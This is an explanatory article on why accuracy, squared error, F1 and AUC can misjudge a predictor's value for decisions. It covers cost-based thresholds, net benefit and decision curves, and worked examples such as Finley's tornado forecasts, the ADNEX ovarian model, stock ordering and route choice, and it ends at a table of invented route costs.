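# Predictive accuracy and decision loss: why squared error and misclassification rate can mislead about the value of a predictor

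## Predictions, actions and the measures used to score them

A predictor is a rule that turns what someone knows about a case (a patient's symptoms, yesterday's weather map) into a guess about something they don't yet know. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually judge a predictor by how closely its guesses match what then happens. People who use predictors mostly want to make good decisions, and they can end up making worse ones with a predictor whose guesses are closer.

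If 1% of people have a disease, a rule that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate. In a town of 1,000, it is right about 990 people and misses all 10 who are ill. A test that flags 50 people, including 9 of the 10 who are ill, makes 42 mistakes (41 false alarms and one missed case), so it is 95.8% accurate. But if a needless follow-up does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does 100, the rule's mistakes do 1,000 units of harm and the test's do 141.

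In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of which were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

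Finley made 95 mistakes, whereas a constant forecast of "no tornado" would have produced only 51. But Finley correctly forecast 28 tornadoes that the constant forecast would have missed, while giving 72 false alarms. His forecasts were therefore better if a missed tornado does more harm than about 2.6 false alarms (72 divided by 28), and most people at risk from tornadoes would put that ratio much higher.

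### From data to consequence

A prediction sits in the middle of a chain:

data → prediction → action → consequence

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, use the first three links to describe any procedure that makes a prediction from data and then acts as if the prediction were accurate. The harm or benefit arises at the last link. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, writes this harm or benefit as a utility that depends on both the action and the true state of the world.

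A road manager must decide whether to grit a road on a winter evening. The data are past weather records and that day's readings, the prediction is whether the road will freeze, and the action is to send out the gritting lorries or leave them in the depot. The consequence is a bill for salt, a crash, or neither. Accuracy compares the prediction with the weather, so anyone can compute it without knowing how bad a crash would be or whether the forecast informs any decision. Loss depends on the consequence, which the forecast affects only through what the manager does.

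Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a weather forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches the observations, from its value, meaning the benefit decision makers get by using it. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. In another of the guide's examples, a model predicts isolated thunderstorms, and storms do occur in the region, but not at the predicted locations. This forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it could be very useful to someone writing a public warning.

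Researchers nonetheless tend to treat prediction as a self-contained problem, a habit that Dominitz and Manski (2025) criticise in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*. The habit is understandable, because people who build predictors often do not know who will use them or how much harm the users' mistakes will do, and they can report accuracy without knowing either.

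### The measures

A **point prediction** is a single value, $\hat{y} = f(x)$, where $x$ is what the forecaster observes and $f$ is the fitted rule. Examples are "the road will fall to −1°C" and "ice", where "ice" is coded as 1 and "no ice" as 0. A **probability forecast** is a number $p$ between 0 and 1 for the chance of the event given $x$, such as "a 30% chance of ice".

**Squared error** is $(y - \hat{y})^2$, where $y$ is the value that occurs and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted value. A forecast of −1°C on a night that reaches 2°C has a squared error of 9. The average over many cases is the mean squared error.

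The **misclassification rate** is the share of cases in the wrong class:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

Here $1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. If 6 of 100 nightly predictions of "ice" or "no ice" are wrong, the misclassification rate is 6% and the accuracy is 94%.

Mean squared error equals the misclassification rate when the outcome $y$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$ can each only be 0 or 1. The squared difference is 0 if they agree and 1 if they disagree, so $(y - \hat{y})^2 = 1[\hat{y} \neq y]$ for every prediction, and the averages are equal. For example, if 1% of people are sick and a rule labels everyone healthy, its misclassification rate and mean squared error are both 0.01.

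As Dominitz and Manski point out, mean squared error equals the misclassification rate only when both the prediction and the outcome are 0 or 1. If the predictor gives everyone in the town a 1% chance of illness instead of predicting "healthy", the mean squared error becomes 0.0099, but the misclassification rate is undefined until someone decides which probabilities count as "ill". For yes/no predictions, replacing the misclassification rate with mean squared error doesn't change the score, so it doesn't address criticisms of the misclassification rate.

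**Calibration** is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, or $P(y = 1 \mid p) = p$. For example, ice should form on 30% of the nights with a 30% forecast. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Simeone notes that a forecaster who ignores all the evidence and always announces the overall frequency is calibrated. Telling each of the 1,000 townspeople that they have a 1% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated but does not help in choosing whom to examine.

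Calibration still gives decision makers a guarantee. If they take the forecasts at face value and calculate the loss they should expect, their average loss will match it, whatever their loss function. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls this guarantee "no surprises". Simeone adds that someone who has only a calibrated forecast can't do better on average than by taking it at face value. A more informative forecast might lead to a much lower loss.

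**Held-out data** are cases that the builder keeps away from the fitting and uses only for testing. With $m$ held-out cases and a score $S$, the test result is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{held out}} S(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Suppose an analyst fits a frost model to 800 nights chosen at random from 1,000 and scores it on the other 200. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this split as an old practice that shared benchmarks turned into the way a whole field ranks its methods. (K-fold cross-validation repeats the split several ways, and the common task framework gives the hidden cases to a referee.) The split keeps a model from scoring well merely by memorising its training cases, but it doesn't show whether $S$ is the right score. The analyst could calculate $S$ with the manager's costs as easily as with squared error, but people seldom do.

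**Decision loss**, written $L(a, y)$, is the harm from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, measured in the decision maker's own terms. If gritting a road causes a loss of 1 unit whatever the weather, and leaving an icy road ungritted causes a loss of 5, then $L(\text{grit}, \text{ice}) = 1$ and $L(\text{no grit}, \text{ice}) = 5$.

**Regret** removes the part of the loss that no choice could have avoided:

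$$L(a, s) - \min_{d} L(d, s)$$

where $s$ stands for the circumstances and $d$ runs over the available actions. Suppose the true chance of ice is 30%. Gritting costs 1, and leaving the lorries in the depot costs 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 on average. A manager with a faulty forecast of 10% expects to lose only 0.5 by staying put, and so stays put. The regret is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

Dominitz and Manski take "the circumstances" to include the true probability but not the outcome. They compare the manager's choice with the best decision for someone who knew that probability, so the regret is 0.5 whether or not the night stays dry. If the comparison were made in hindsight, leaving the lorries would carry no regret on a dry night. The forecast also depends on which training sample was drawn, so they average regret across the possible samples by multiplying the probability of making the wrong choice by the welfare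 lost when the choice is wrong. If one training sample in five would lead to the faulty forecast, the average regret on such nights is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

### How accuracy and loss come apart

The most familiar cause is unequal costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, charge $c$ for a false alarm and $1 - c$ for a miss, count regret from perfect foresight, and show that

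$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2 \times \text{regret} \quad \text{when } c = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At $c = 1/2$, every mistake adds a loss of 1/2, so regret is half the misclassification rate. Ranking predictors by accuracy therefore ranks them by loss for someone who finds both kinds of mistake equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that person would have to be indifferent between a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), accuracy was the most common measure for yes/no classifiers, and more than half the papers used it.

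In medicine, false positives and false negatives are almost never equally harmful. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ovarian tumours, where failing to refer a woman with cancer for advanced surgery is typically worse than operating too extensively on a benign growth. They review 32 performance measures and warn against concluding from good statistical scores alone that a model can guide surgery.

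Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still differ in value. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) gives an example in which a third of cases certainly belong to one class, a third certainly belong to the other, and the middle third are coin flips. A classifier that gets the certain cases right is 83% accurate however it splits the coin flips. If a correct prediction is worth 3 to people in one class and 1 to people in the other, putting the whole middle third in the high-value class yields an average of 1.83 per person, while putting it in the low-value class yields 1.5. The choice between them is about whom to serve, and it does not affect accuracy. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues more generally that maximising accuracy already implies a view about social preferences.

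A score can also mislead by rewarding forecasts of the wrong feature of the outcome. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and reported the true mean for each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides that distance by the forecast.

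The mean minimizes expected squared error, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. For this skewed quantity, the median is less than half the mean. A firm budgeting for the total over many days needs the mean. If it chose its forecaster by absolute error, it would pick the pessimistic one, whose forecast is a twentieth of the long-run average.

The effect of an error also depends on whether it changes the decision. Suppose the road manager grits whenever the forecast low is below zero. A forecast of 12°C when the low is 6°C has a squared error of 36 but doesn't change the decision, because the roads don't need grit at either temperature. A forecast of 0.5°C when the low is −0.5°C has a squared error of only 1 but leaves ice on an untreated road. A new model could therefore halve the mean squared error by improving forecasts for mild nights without preventing any crashes.

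The population a predictor is used on can also differ from the one it was tested on. If a frost model is tested only on held-out nights from valley roads, a good score doesn't show that it will work on a mountain pass. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy on test sets is the criterion of a good model. David Cox answered that prediction under conditions quite different from the data becomes more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman wrote "I agree" in his reply, which Dominitz and Manski quote.

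Finally, the action may change the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. They now die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy, as the model predicted, so the model separates short survivors from long ones even better than before. Effective prevention has the opposite effect. If doctors treat people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack and the treatment works, fewer of them have heart attacks and the predictions look less accurate.

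### When the two agree exactly

Accuracy and loss are identical when the action is the prediction and the loss is the score. In Gneiting's formal account, a general decision problem has a set of possible outcomes, a set of possible actions, and a loss for each pairing of the two. Point forecasting is the special case in which the two sets are the same, so the decision maker only has to name a value, and the scoring function gives the loss.

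In some problems, the prediction is itself the action, and the measure used to score it determines the loss. A forecasting contest that pays by squared error is one example. Another is a machine that sorts parcels into two vans, if a parcel in the wrong van costs one extra trip whichever van it is. Choosing the van is the prediction, and the total cost is the number of misclassified parcels times the price of a trip. Because that price is the same for every error, the more accurate of two machines is the better one to buy.

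For the rule that labels everyone healthy, the labels "ill" and "healthy" lead directly to treating or not treating, but the misclassification rate counts both kinds of mistake equally even though they do different amounts of harm. The temperature forecast doesn't lead directly to an action. The road manager still has to decide whether to send out lorries, and the loss depends on that decision rather than on how many degrees the forecast is off by.

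## Choosing between two actions: from costs to a decision threshold

Many decisions that rest on a prediction have only two options. A bank lends or refuses, a judge releases a defendant before trial or keeps him in jail, and a doctor operates or waits. The better option changes when the probability of the predicted event crosses a threshold, and we can calculate that threshold from the losses for each possible outcome alone.

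### Deriving the threshold

Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, studied a doctor who must choose between surveillance (option A) and aggressive treatment (option B) for a patient who may or may not be ill. That makes four possible outcomes, each with its own welfare $U$:

| | Patient is ill ($y=1$) | Patient is well ($y=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | $U(A,1)$ | $U(A,0)$ |
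| Aggressive treatment | $U(B,1)$ | $U(B,0)$ |

Dominitz and Manski assume that treatment is better for someone who is ill, so $U(B,1) > U(A,1)$, and that surveillance is better for someone who is well, so $U(A,0) > U(B,0)$. They also assume that treatment changes only how much harm the disease does and which side effects the patient suffers, not whether the patient has the disease.

Let $p$ be the probability that the patient is ill. Choosing treatment over surveillance changes expected welfare by

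$$p\,[U(B,1)-U(A,1)] \;-\; (1-p)\,[U(A,0)-U(B,0)]$$

The first square bracket is what an ill patient loses by going untreated, which is the cost of a false negative, $C_{FN}$. The second is what a healthy patient loses by having the treatment, the cost of a false positive, $C_{FP}$. Treatment is better when $p\,C_{FN}$ is larger than $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, which happens when $p$ is above the **decision threshold**

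$$t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Dominitz and Manski trace the formula to Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 and 1980 papers on medical decisions. Elkan derived it again for machine learning in 2001.

Both costs are differences between two outcomes, which is easy to get wrong. The road manager loses 5 if an icy road goes ungritted, but a false negative costs only 4, because gritting would have cost 1 anyway. The threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

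The formula becomes simpler still if treatment always cures the disease, as when a surgeon removes a small tumour that may be malignant. Welfare after surgery is then the same for everyone. On a scale where a healthy person under surveillance has a welfare of 1 and an ill person under surveillance has a welfare of 0, if surgery leaves people at 0.9, the threshold is 1 − 0.9, again 10%.

On this scale, the loss from a wrong choice is the distance between the true probability and the threshold. If a patient's true risk is 25% and a model's estimate of 9% leads the doctor not to operate, the patient's expected welfare is 0.15 lower. An estimate of 90% would cause no loss, because the doctor would also operate if she knew the true risk.

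Different patients can have different thresholds. Dominitz and Manski note that advice on screening for colorectal cancer implies a higher threshold at ages 76 to 85 than at 50 to 75. Above 85, the harms of screening probably outweigh the benefits whatever the patient's risk of cancer, so the threshold is in effect 100%.

The derivation treats $p$ as the true probability. A doctor who has only a model's estimate may do better with a different cutoff if the model is wrong. Dominitz and Manski look for the combination of model and cutoff that keeps worst-case regret small.

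### Accuracy assumes a threshold of one half

The misclassification rate counts every mistake as 1, so $C_{FP} = C_{FN} = 1$ and the formula gives a threshold of 1/2. Counting errors directly gives the same threshold. The label "ill" is wrong with probability $1-p$ and the label "well" with probability $p$, so "ill" is less likely to be wrong only when $p$ is above 1/2.

Many machine-learning researchers classify at a probability threshold of one half by default. Dominitz and Manski call this a convention with no clear principle behind it, except where the two mistakes are equally harmful and the model is correct. Medical guidelines often use very different thresholds. The US National Comprehensive Cancer Network recommends preventive treatment for women whose five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%, which implies that leaving a future patient untreated is about 58 times as bad as treating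 a woman who would have stayed well. A clinic that used one half instead would treat almost nobody. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of the 1.7% in the guideline's documentation, and they find it curious that the figure doesn't vary with age or other illnesses.

The formula for the threshold contains no term for how common the illness is. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish imbalance, which is a feature of the population, from the costs of mistakes, which belong to the decision. Yet researchers who notice that accuracy misleads when an illness is rare often blame the rarity, and a popular remedy is to rebalance the training data by giving more weight to the rare outcome or less to the common one. Dominitz and Manski say they are perplexed that advocates of rebalancing don't explain why imbalance is a problem. They quote Elkan's alternative, which is to fit the model to the data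 as they are and then use its probabilities and the costs to find the best decision.

### Two tests for a thousand people

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill, and a missed case carries a loss of 9 and a false alarm a loss of 1. Rule A flags 60% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of the people who are well (its specificity). Rule B has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%.

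| | Ill people found | Ill people missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 60 | 40 | 18 | 94.2% | 378 |
| Rule B | 90 | 10 | 135 | 85.5% | 225 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 900 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10.0% | 900 |

Rule B makes more mistakes than rule A (145 versus 58) but does much less harm. Treating nobody is also more accurate than rule B, but it does four times as much harm.

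Compared with rule A, rule B finds 30 more people who are ill and raises 117 more false alarms, or 3.9 for each extra case. Rule B is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed case is more than 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm, even if they would put the ratio well below 9. A ratio above 3.9 corresponds to a treatment threshold below about 20%.

### Net benefit and decision curves

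A loss of 225 is hard to interpret without knowing the units. **Net benefit** expresses the same information as a number of ill people found, per person assessed:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

$TP$ is the number of true positives (ill people whom the rule flags), $FP$ the number of false positives, and $N$ the number of people assessed. The last fraction is the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false positives offset one true positive.

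Rule A has a net benefit of 0.060 − 0.018/9 = 0.058, and rule B has 0.090 − 0.135/9 = 0.075. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of 0. Rule B therefore has the same net benefit as a test that finds 75 ill people per 1,000 tested with no false alarms.

The formula seems to leave out the missed cases, but it includes them indirectly, since every ill person whom a rule misses is one fewer true positive. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit is regret on another scale. In the terms used here,

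$$\text{net benefit} = \text{prevalence} - \frac{\text{loss}}{N \times C_{FN}}$$

where prevalence is the share of people who are ill. For rule B this is 0.1 − 225/9,000 = 0.075. At any one threshold, then, the rule with the highest net benefit is also the rule with the lowest loss.

Vickers and Elkin introduced **decision curve analysis** in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted something more relevant to the clinic than the usual statistical measures and less unwieldy than a full decision analysis. The analyst plots net benefit against the threshold, with one curve for each model or test and one each for treating everyone and treating nobody. Some points on the curves for the 1,000 people are:

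| Threshold | Treat nobody | Treat everyone | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.091 | 0.060 | 0.089 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.000 | 0.058 | 0.075 |
| 30% | 0 | −0.286 | 0.052 | 0.032 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.500 | 0.048 | 0.000 |

Below a threshold of about 1.3%, a missed case is so much worse than a false alarm that treating everyone without testing is best. Rule B is best between 1.3% and about 20%, and rule A is best between 20% and about 77%. Above 77%, the harm of treatment is so great that treating nobody is best.

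Rules A and B each flag a fixed set of people, whatever the threshold. With a model that gives probabilities, the analyst uses the threshold both to decide whom the model flags and to weight the false positives, as *Decision curve analysis* explains. A model whose probabilities are badly wrong near the threshold flags the wrong people, and its net benefit can fall below that of treating everyone or treating nobody.

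### Which measures reflect costs

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the final version of a review by Van Calster and colleagues, checks 32 measures for two properties. The first is being proper, meaning that no model can expect to score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. The second is having a clear purpose, either to describe statistical performance alone or to assess decisions with the costs of mistakes properly included.

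Of the 32 measures, 17 met both conditions, 14 met only one, and the F1 score met neither. The 17 include the Brier score and all six measures of calibration. Only three of the 32 properly include costs: net benefit, net benefit divided by prevalence, and expected cost, which is the total cost of both kinds of mistake at the cutoff that minimizes it.

Accuracy fails the first condition at any threshold other than one half. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk of disease is at least 10%, using a model that gives the correct probabilities. The model correctly flags people whose risk is between 10% and 50%, but most of them turn out to be well, and each one who does counts as an error. A model that understated their risks enough to leave them unflagged would have higher accuracy.

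The review's worked example contains a case of exactly this. ADNEX is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Its developers fitted it to 5,909 patients. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women from a later study, 434 of whom had cancer. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without. But it understated the risks overall, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. The researchers corrected the probabilities, using the same 894 women, and calculated every measure again:

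| ADNEX at a 10% threshold | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 score | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Sensitivity | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The corrected model finds about 13 more cancers but leads to about 105 more needless operations, or roughly 8 for each additional cancer found. The 10% threshold allows up to 9, so the correction is barely worthwhile and net benefit rises slightly, even though accuracy falls sharply.

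ADNEX's net benefit of 0.443 means little without the default strategies for comparison. By the same formula, giving all 894 women advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0.428. Using the model instead is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women a needless advanced operation without missing any more cancers. That is a real gain, but 0.443 alone might suggest a larger one because it is close to the highest possible net benefit, which equals the prevalence (49% in this group).

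It also does not carry over directly to other hospitals. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, a review of tests of the model at many centres, found an average net benefit of 0.28 at the same threshold. For the version of the model without the CA125 blood test, the plausible range for a new centre was 0.05 to 0.68. The review estimated a 91% chance that this version would be useful in a new centre, and a 95% chance for the version with the blood test.

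### F scores

The F1 score has become common in medical research along with machine learning. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found fewer than 100 papers in the PubMed database that mentioned it in 2013 and nearly 3,000 in 2023. It combines precision (the share of flagged people who are ill) with sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall:

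$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

$FN$ is the number of ill people missed. A missed case and a false alarm add the same amount to the denominator, and healthy people whom the test correctly clears aren't counted at all. In the 1,000-person example, rule A has an F1 of 0.67 and rule B has 0.55, so choosing by F1, as by accuracy, selects the more harmful rule.

Assel and Vickers imagined four tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have and that is fatal if doctors miss it. They assumed doctors would do up to 10 biopsies to find one cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. The table also includes the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a measure of how well a test separates ill people from healthy ones.

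| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit at 10% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 90% | 60% | 0.111 | 0.75 |
| Sensitive | 90% | 60% | 51% | 0.144 | 0.75 |
| Highly sensitive | 95% | 50% | 48% | 0.146 | 0.725 |
| Extremely sensitive | 99% | 47% | 48% | 0.151 | 0.73 |
| Biopsy everyone | 100% | 0% | 33% | 0.111 | 0.50 |

F1 is highest for the specific test, which misses 40% of the cancers and is worth no more than doing a biopsy on everyone.

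F1 is the case $\beta = 1$ of a general score, $F_\beta$, which gives sensitivity more weight when $\beta$ is above 1. An analyst using $F_\beta$ would need a new $\beta$ each time the prevalence changed, even if nobody had changed their mind about the harm of a biopsy. Setting $\beta$ to 3 puts the four tests in the right order when 20% of patients have cancer. If only 12.5% do and the doctors' threshold stays at 10%, moving from the sensitive test to the extremely sensitive one takes about 11 more biopsies for each extra cancer found. That is more than the doctors will accept, yet $F_3$ is still highest for the extremely sensitive test. Few people adjust $\beta$ in practice; PubMed had 13,531 records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score".

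The four tests are invented, and the comparison favours net benefit by design. "No more than 10 biopsies per cancer" is equivalent to a 10% threshold, so net benefit was bound to match it. But anyone who would accept that trade-off, a reasonable one for a dangerous cancer, would still choose the worst of the four tests by maximising F1.

### What the area under the ROC curve is for

An ROC curve plots a model's true positive rate (its sensitivity) against its false positive rate as the cutoff moves from 0 to 1. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area is 0.5 for a model that can't tell them apart and 1 for a model that always can.

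Dominitz and Manski know of no coherent way to use the ROC curve to choose a treatment. Its two rates describe people whose condition is already known, whereas a doctor needs the probability that a patient is ill. Following a 2009 paper by Hand, Flores and colleagues add that the area under the curve implies a judgement about costs. For a calibrated model, the area is an average of regret over many thresholds, weighted according to the model's scores, so two models can be judged by different costs even when they score the same patients.

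Van Calster and colleagues defend the area under the ROC curve as a measure of discrimination, the ability to separate people who have the condition from people who don't. They don't consider it misleading when an illness is rare, because it was never meant to reflect costs. Poor discrimination suggests that a model needs better predictors. They recommend reporting the area alongside a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the condition. They also accept that the area alone can't show that a model is useful, however high it is.

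The two positions differ less than they seem to, since neither recommends adopting a model because of its area under the ROC curve. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its area at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. In Assel and Vickers's table, the specific and sensitive tests have the same area, but at the 10% threshold only the sensitive one is better than biopsying everyone.

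McGeechan, Macaskill and colleagues (2014), in *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures*, simulated adding a useful new predictor to a model in populations with different average risks of disease. They treated everyone whose predicted risk was above 20%. The new predictor raised the c-statistic, the equivalent of the area under the ROC curve for this kind of data, by 0.04 to 0.05 whatever the average risk. The gain in net benefit was largest when the average risk was near 20% and shrank towards zero in populations at much higher risk, because ranking people better changes few treatments when almost everyone is far above the cutoff.

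### When people disagree about the costs

The obvious objection to deriving a threshold from costs is that the costs are usually unknown. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy for breast cancer, traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce that weighs the profit from true positives against the loss from false positives. It adds that in most applications the profit and the loss are unknown and impossible to measure.

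Reporting accuracy doesn't avoid the problem of weighing false positives against false negatives, because accuracy counts them as equally bad. A threshold is also easier to obtain than a numerical value for each outcome. Assel and Vickers suggest asking doctors what probability of cancer would lead them to do a biopsy. A doctor who has no answer can't use a cancer prediction model anyway, because they wouldn't know whether to do a biopsy at a predicted risk of 8%.

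Doctors will choose different thresholds, but a range is often enough to judge a model. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a clinician accepts 19 needless advanced operations for each cancer treated, and at 40% only 1.5. Across this whole range, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on nobody, so clinicians at both ends have reason to use it, even though they would operate on different women.

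The range of thresholds for offering tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer is narrower. Flores and colleagues list 1.66%, 2% and 3%. If one model does better than another at every threshold from 1.66% to 3%, we can choose between them without deciding which threshold is right.

A range of thresholds doesn't settle the choice if the decision curves cross inside it. If doctors' thresholds for the 1,000 people run from 5% to 15%, rule B is better for all of them. If they run from 5% to 40%, doctors with thresholds below about 20% should use rule B and the others rule A. A hospital that can buy only one test then has to narrow the range or decide how much weight to give each threshold. Averaging the heights of the decision curves is not a good way to combine the thresholds, because net benefit is measured in true positives, and Flores and colleagues point out that a true positive isn't worth the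 same to patients who feel differently about the side effects of treatment. They average regret over the range instead.

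## Choosing amounts and routes: when squared error is the wrong target

A threshold settles a choice between two actions, but a shopkeeper ordering stock has to choose an amount, and a delivery firm has to choose one route out of thousands. In both cases, people usually fit a model to past data by minimizing squared error and then act as if its predictions were correct. Whether this works depends on what the decision maker needs to know.

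As noted earlier, the mean minimises expected squared error. To see why, let $a$ be any prediction of an outcome $y$ given the information $x$:

$$E[(y-a)^2 \mid x] = \text{Var}(y \mid x) + (E[y \mid x]-a)^2$$

Only the second term depends on $a$, and it is zero when $a$ is the conditional mean, $E[y \mid x]$, the average outcome among cases with the same $x$. A flexible model that minimizes squared error on enough data will come close to this mean. The mean is the right target for only some decisions.

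### Ordering stock

Suppose a shop's daily demand for a product is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The shop must order before it knows the day's demand. Each unit of unmet demand costs 4 in lost profit, and each unit left over costs 1.

We can find the best order size one unit at a time, because adding a unit is a yes/no decision. Ordering a unit that nobody buys costs 1, and failing to order one that somebody wanted costs 4, so the threshold formula gives 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The shop should order each unit whose chance of selling is above that. The 100th unit has a 50% chance of selling. The chance falls to 20% at about the 117th unit, so the shop should stop there.

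In general, if $b$ is the cost of being a unit short, $h$ is the cost of a unit left over and $F(q)$ is the probability that demand is at most $q$, the best order is

$$q^* = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{b}{b+h}\right)$$

Here $b/(b+h)$ is 0.8, so the shop should order the 80% quantile of demand, which is enough on 80% of days. Researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing the demand. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on prediction for planning problems, derives the same rule from a unit's purchase price and the cost of a lost sale.

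| Order | Average units short | Average units left over | Average daily cost | Mean squared error as a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the mean) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 39.9 | 400 |
| 117 (the 80% quantile) | 2.2 | 19.2 | 28.0 | 689 |

Ordering 117 costs 30% less than ordering 100. But as a forecast of demand, 117 has a 72% higher mean squared error, so anyone choosing between them by squared error would order 100.

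If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best order would be the median, which equals the mean for a symmetric distribution like this one. If each unit short cost 9 instead of 4, the best order would rise to about 126, even with the same distribution of demand.

A perfect forecast of the mean also leaves out the spread, which the shop needs to choose its order. For a product with the same mean but a standard deviation of 5, the best order is 104, so two products with identical, correct mean forecasts can need quite different orders.

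The remedy for a single product is to score each forecast by what ordering that amount would have cost the shop: 4 for each unit of unmet demand and 1 for each unsold unit. A model that minimises the average score learns the 80% quantile of demand. As with the parcel-sorting machine, the prediction is then the action, and it is scored by the loss that action causes.

This doesn't always work with several products. Liu cites counterexamples from a study by Er and Liu in which no single set of demand figures gives a planner the best orders. In those cases, the planner needs the whole distribution of demand.

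### Choosing a route

For a driver who wants the shortest average journey, the mean is the right target. Let $c$ be the list of travel times on each road, and let $w$ be a plan, with a 1 for each road the driver takes and a 0 for each of the others. The length of the journey is the sum of the times on the chosen roads, written $c^\top w$. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

$$E[c^\top w \mid x] = E[c \mid x]^\top w$$

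The driver needs to know only the average time on each road, not its spread. Mathematicians call such an objective linear because it is a weighted sum of the uncertain quantities. Liu notes that matching pairs, ranking items and selecting the best few from a list can all take this form.

A model with a lower squared error often doesn't give better routes, even though predicting the mean also minimizes expected squared error. Real models don't get the mean exactly right everywhere, and squared error doesn't depend on whether an error changes the route.

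Liu gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1. The cost of the other varies with $x$, a number from 0 to 8 that represents something the driver can observe, such as the weather. The driver should switch routes where the average cost of the uncertain route crosses 1, at about $x = 1$. Liu draws two straight lines through the data. The least-squares line fits much better, but it crosses 1 at $x = 4$, so a driver who relies on it takes the worse route whenever $x$ is between 1 and 4. The other line fits worse but crosses 1 in the right place.

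Some invented numbers with the same pattern show how this happens:

| $x$ | True average cost | Least-squares line | Flatter line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
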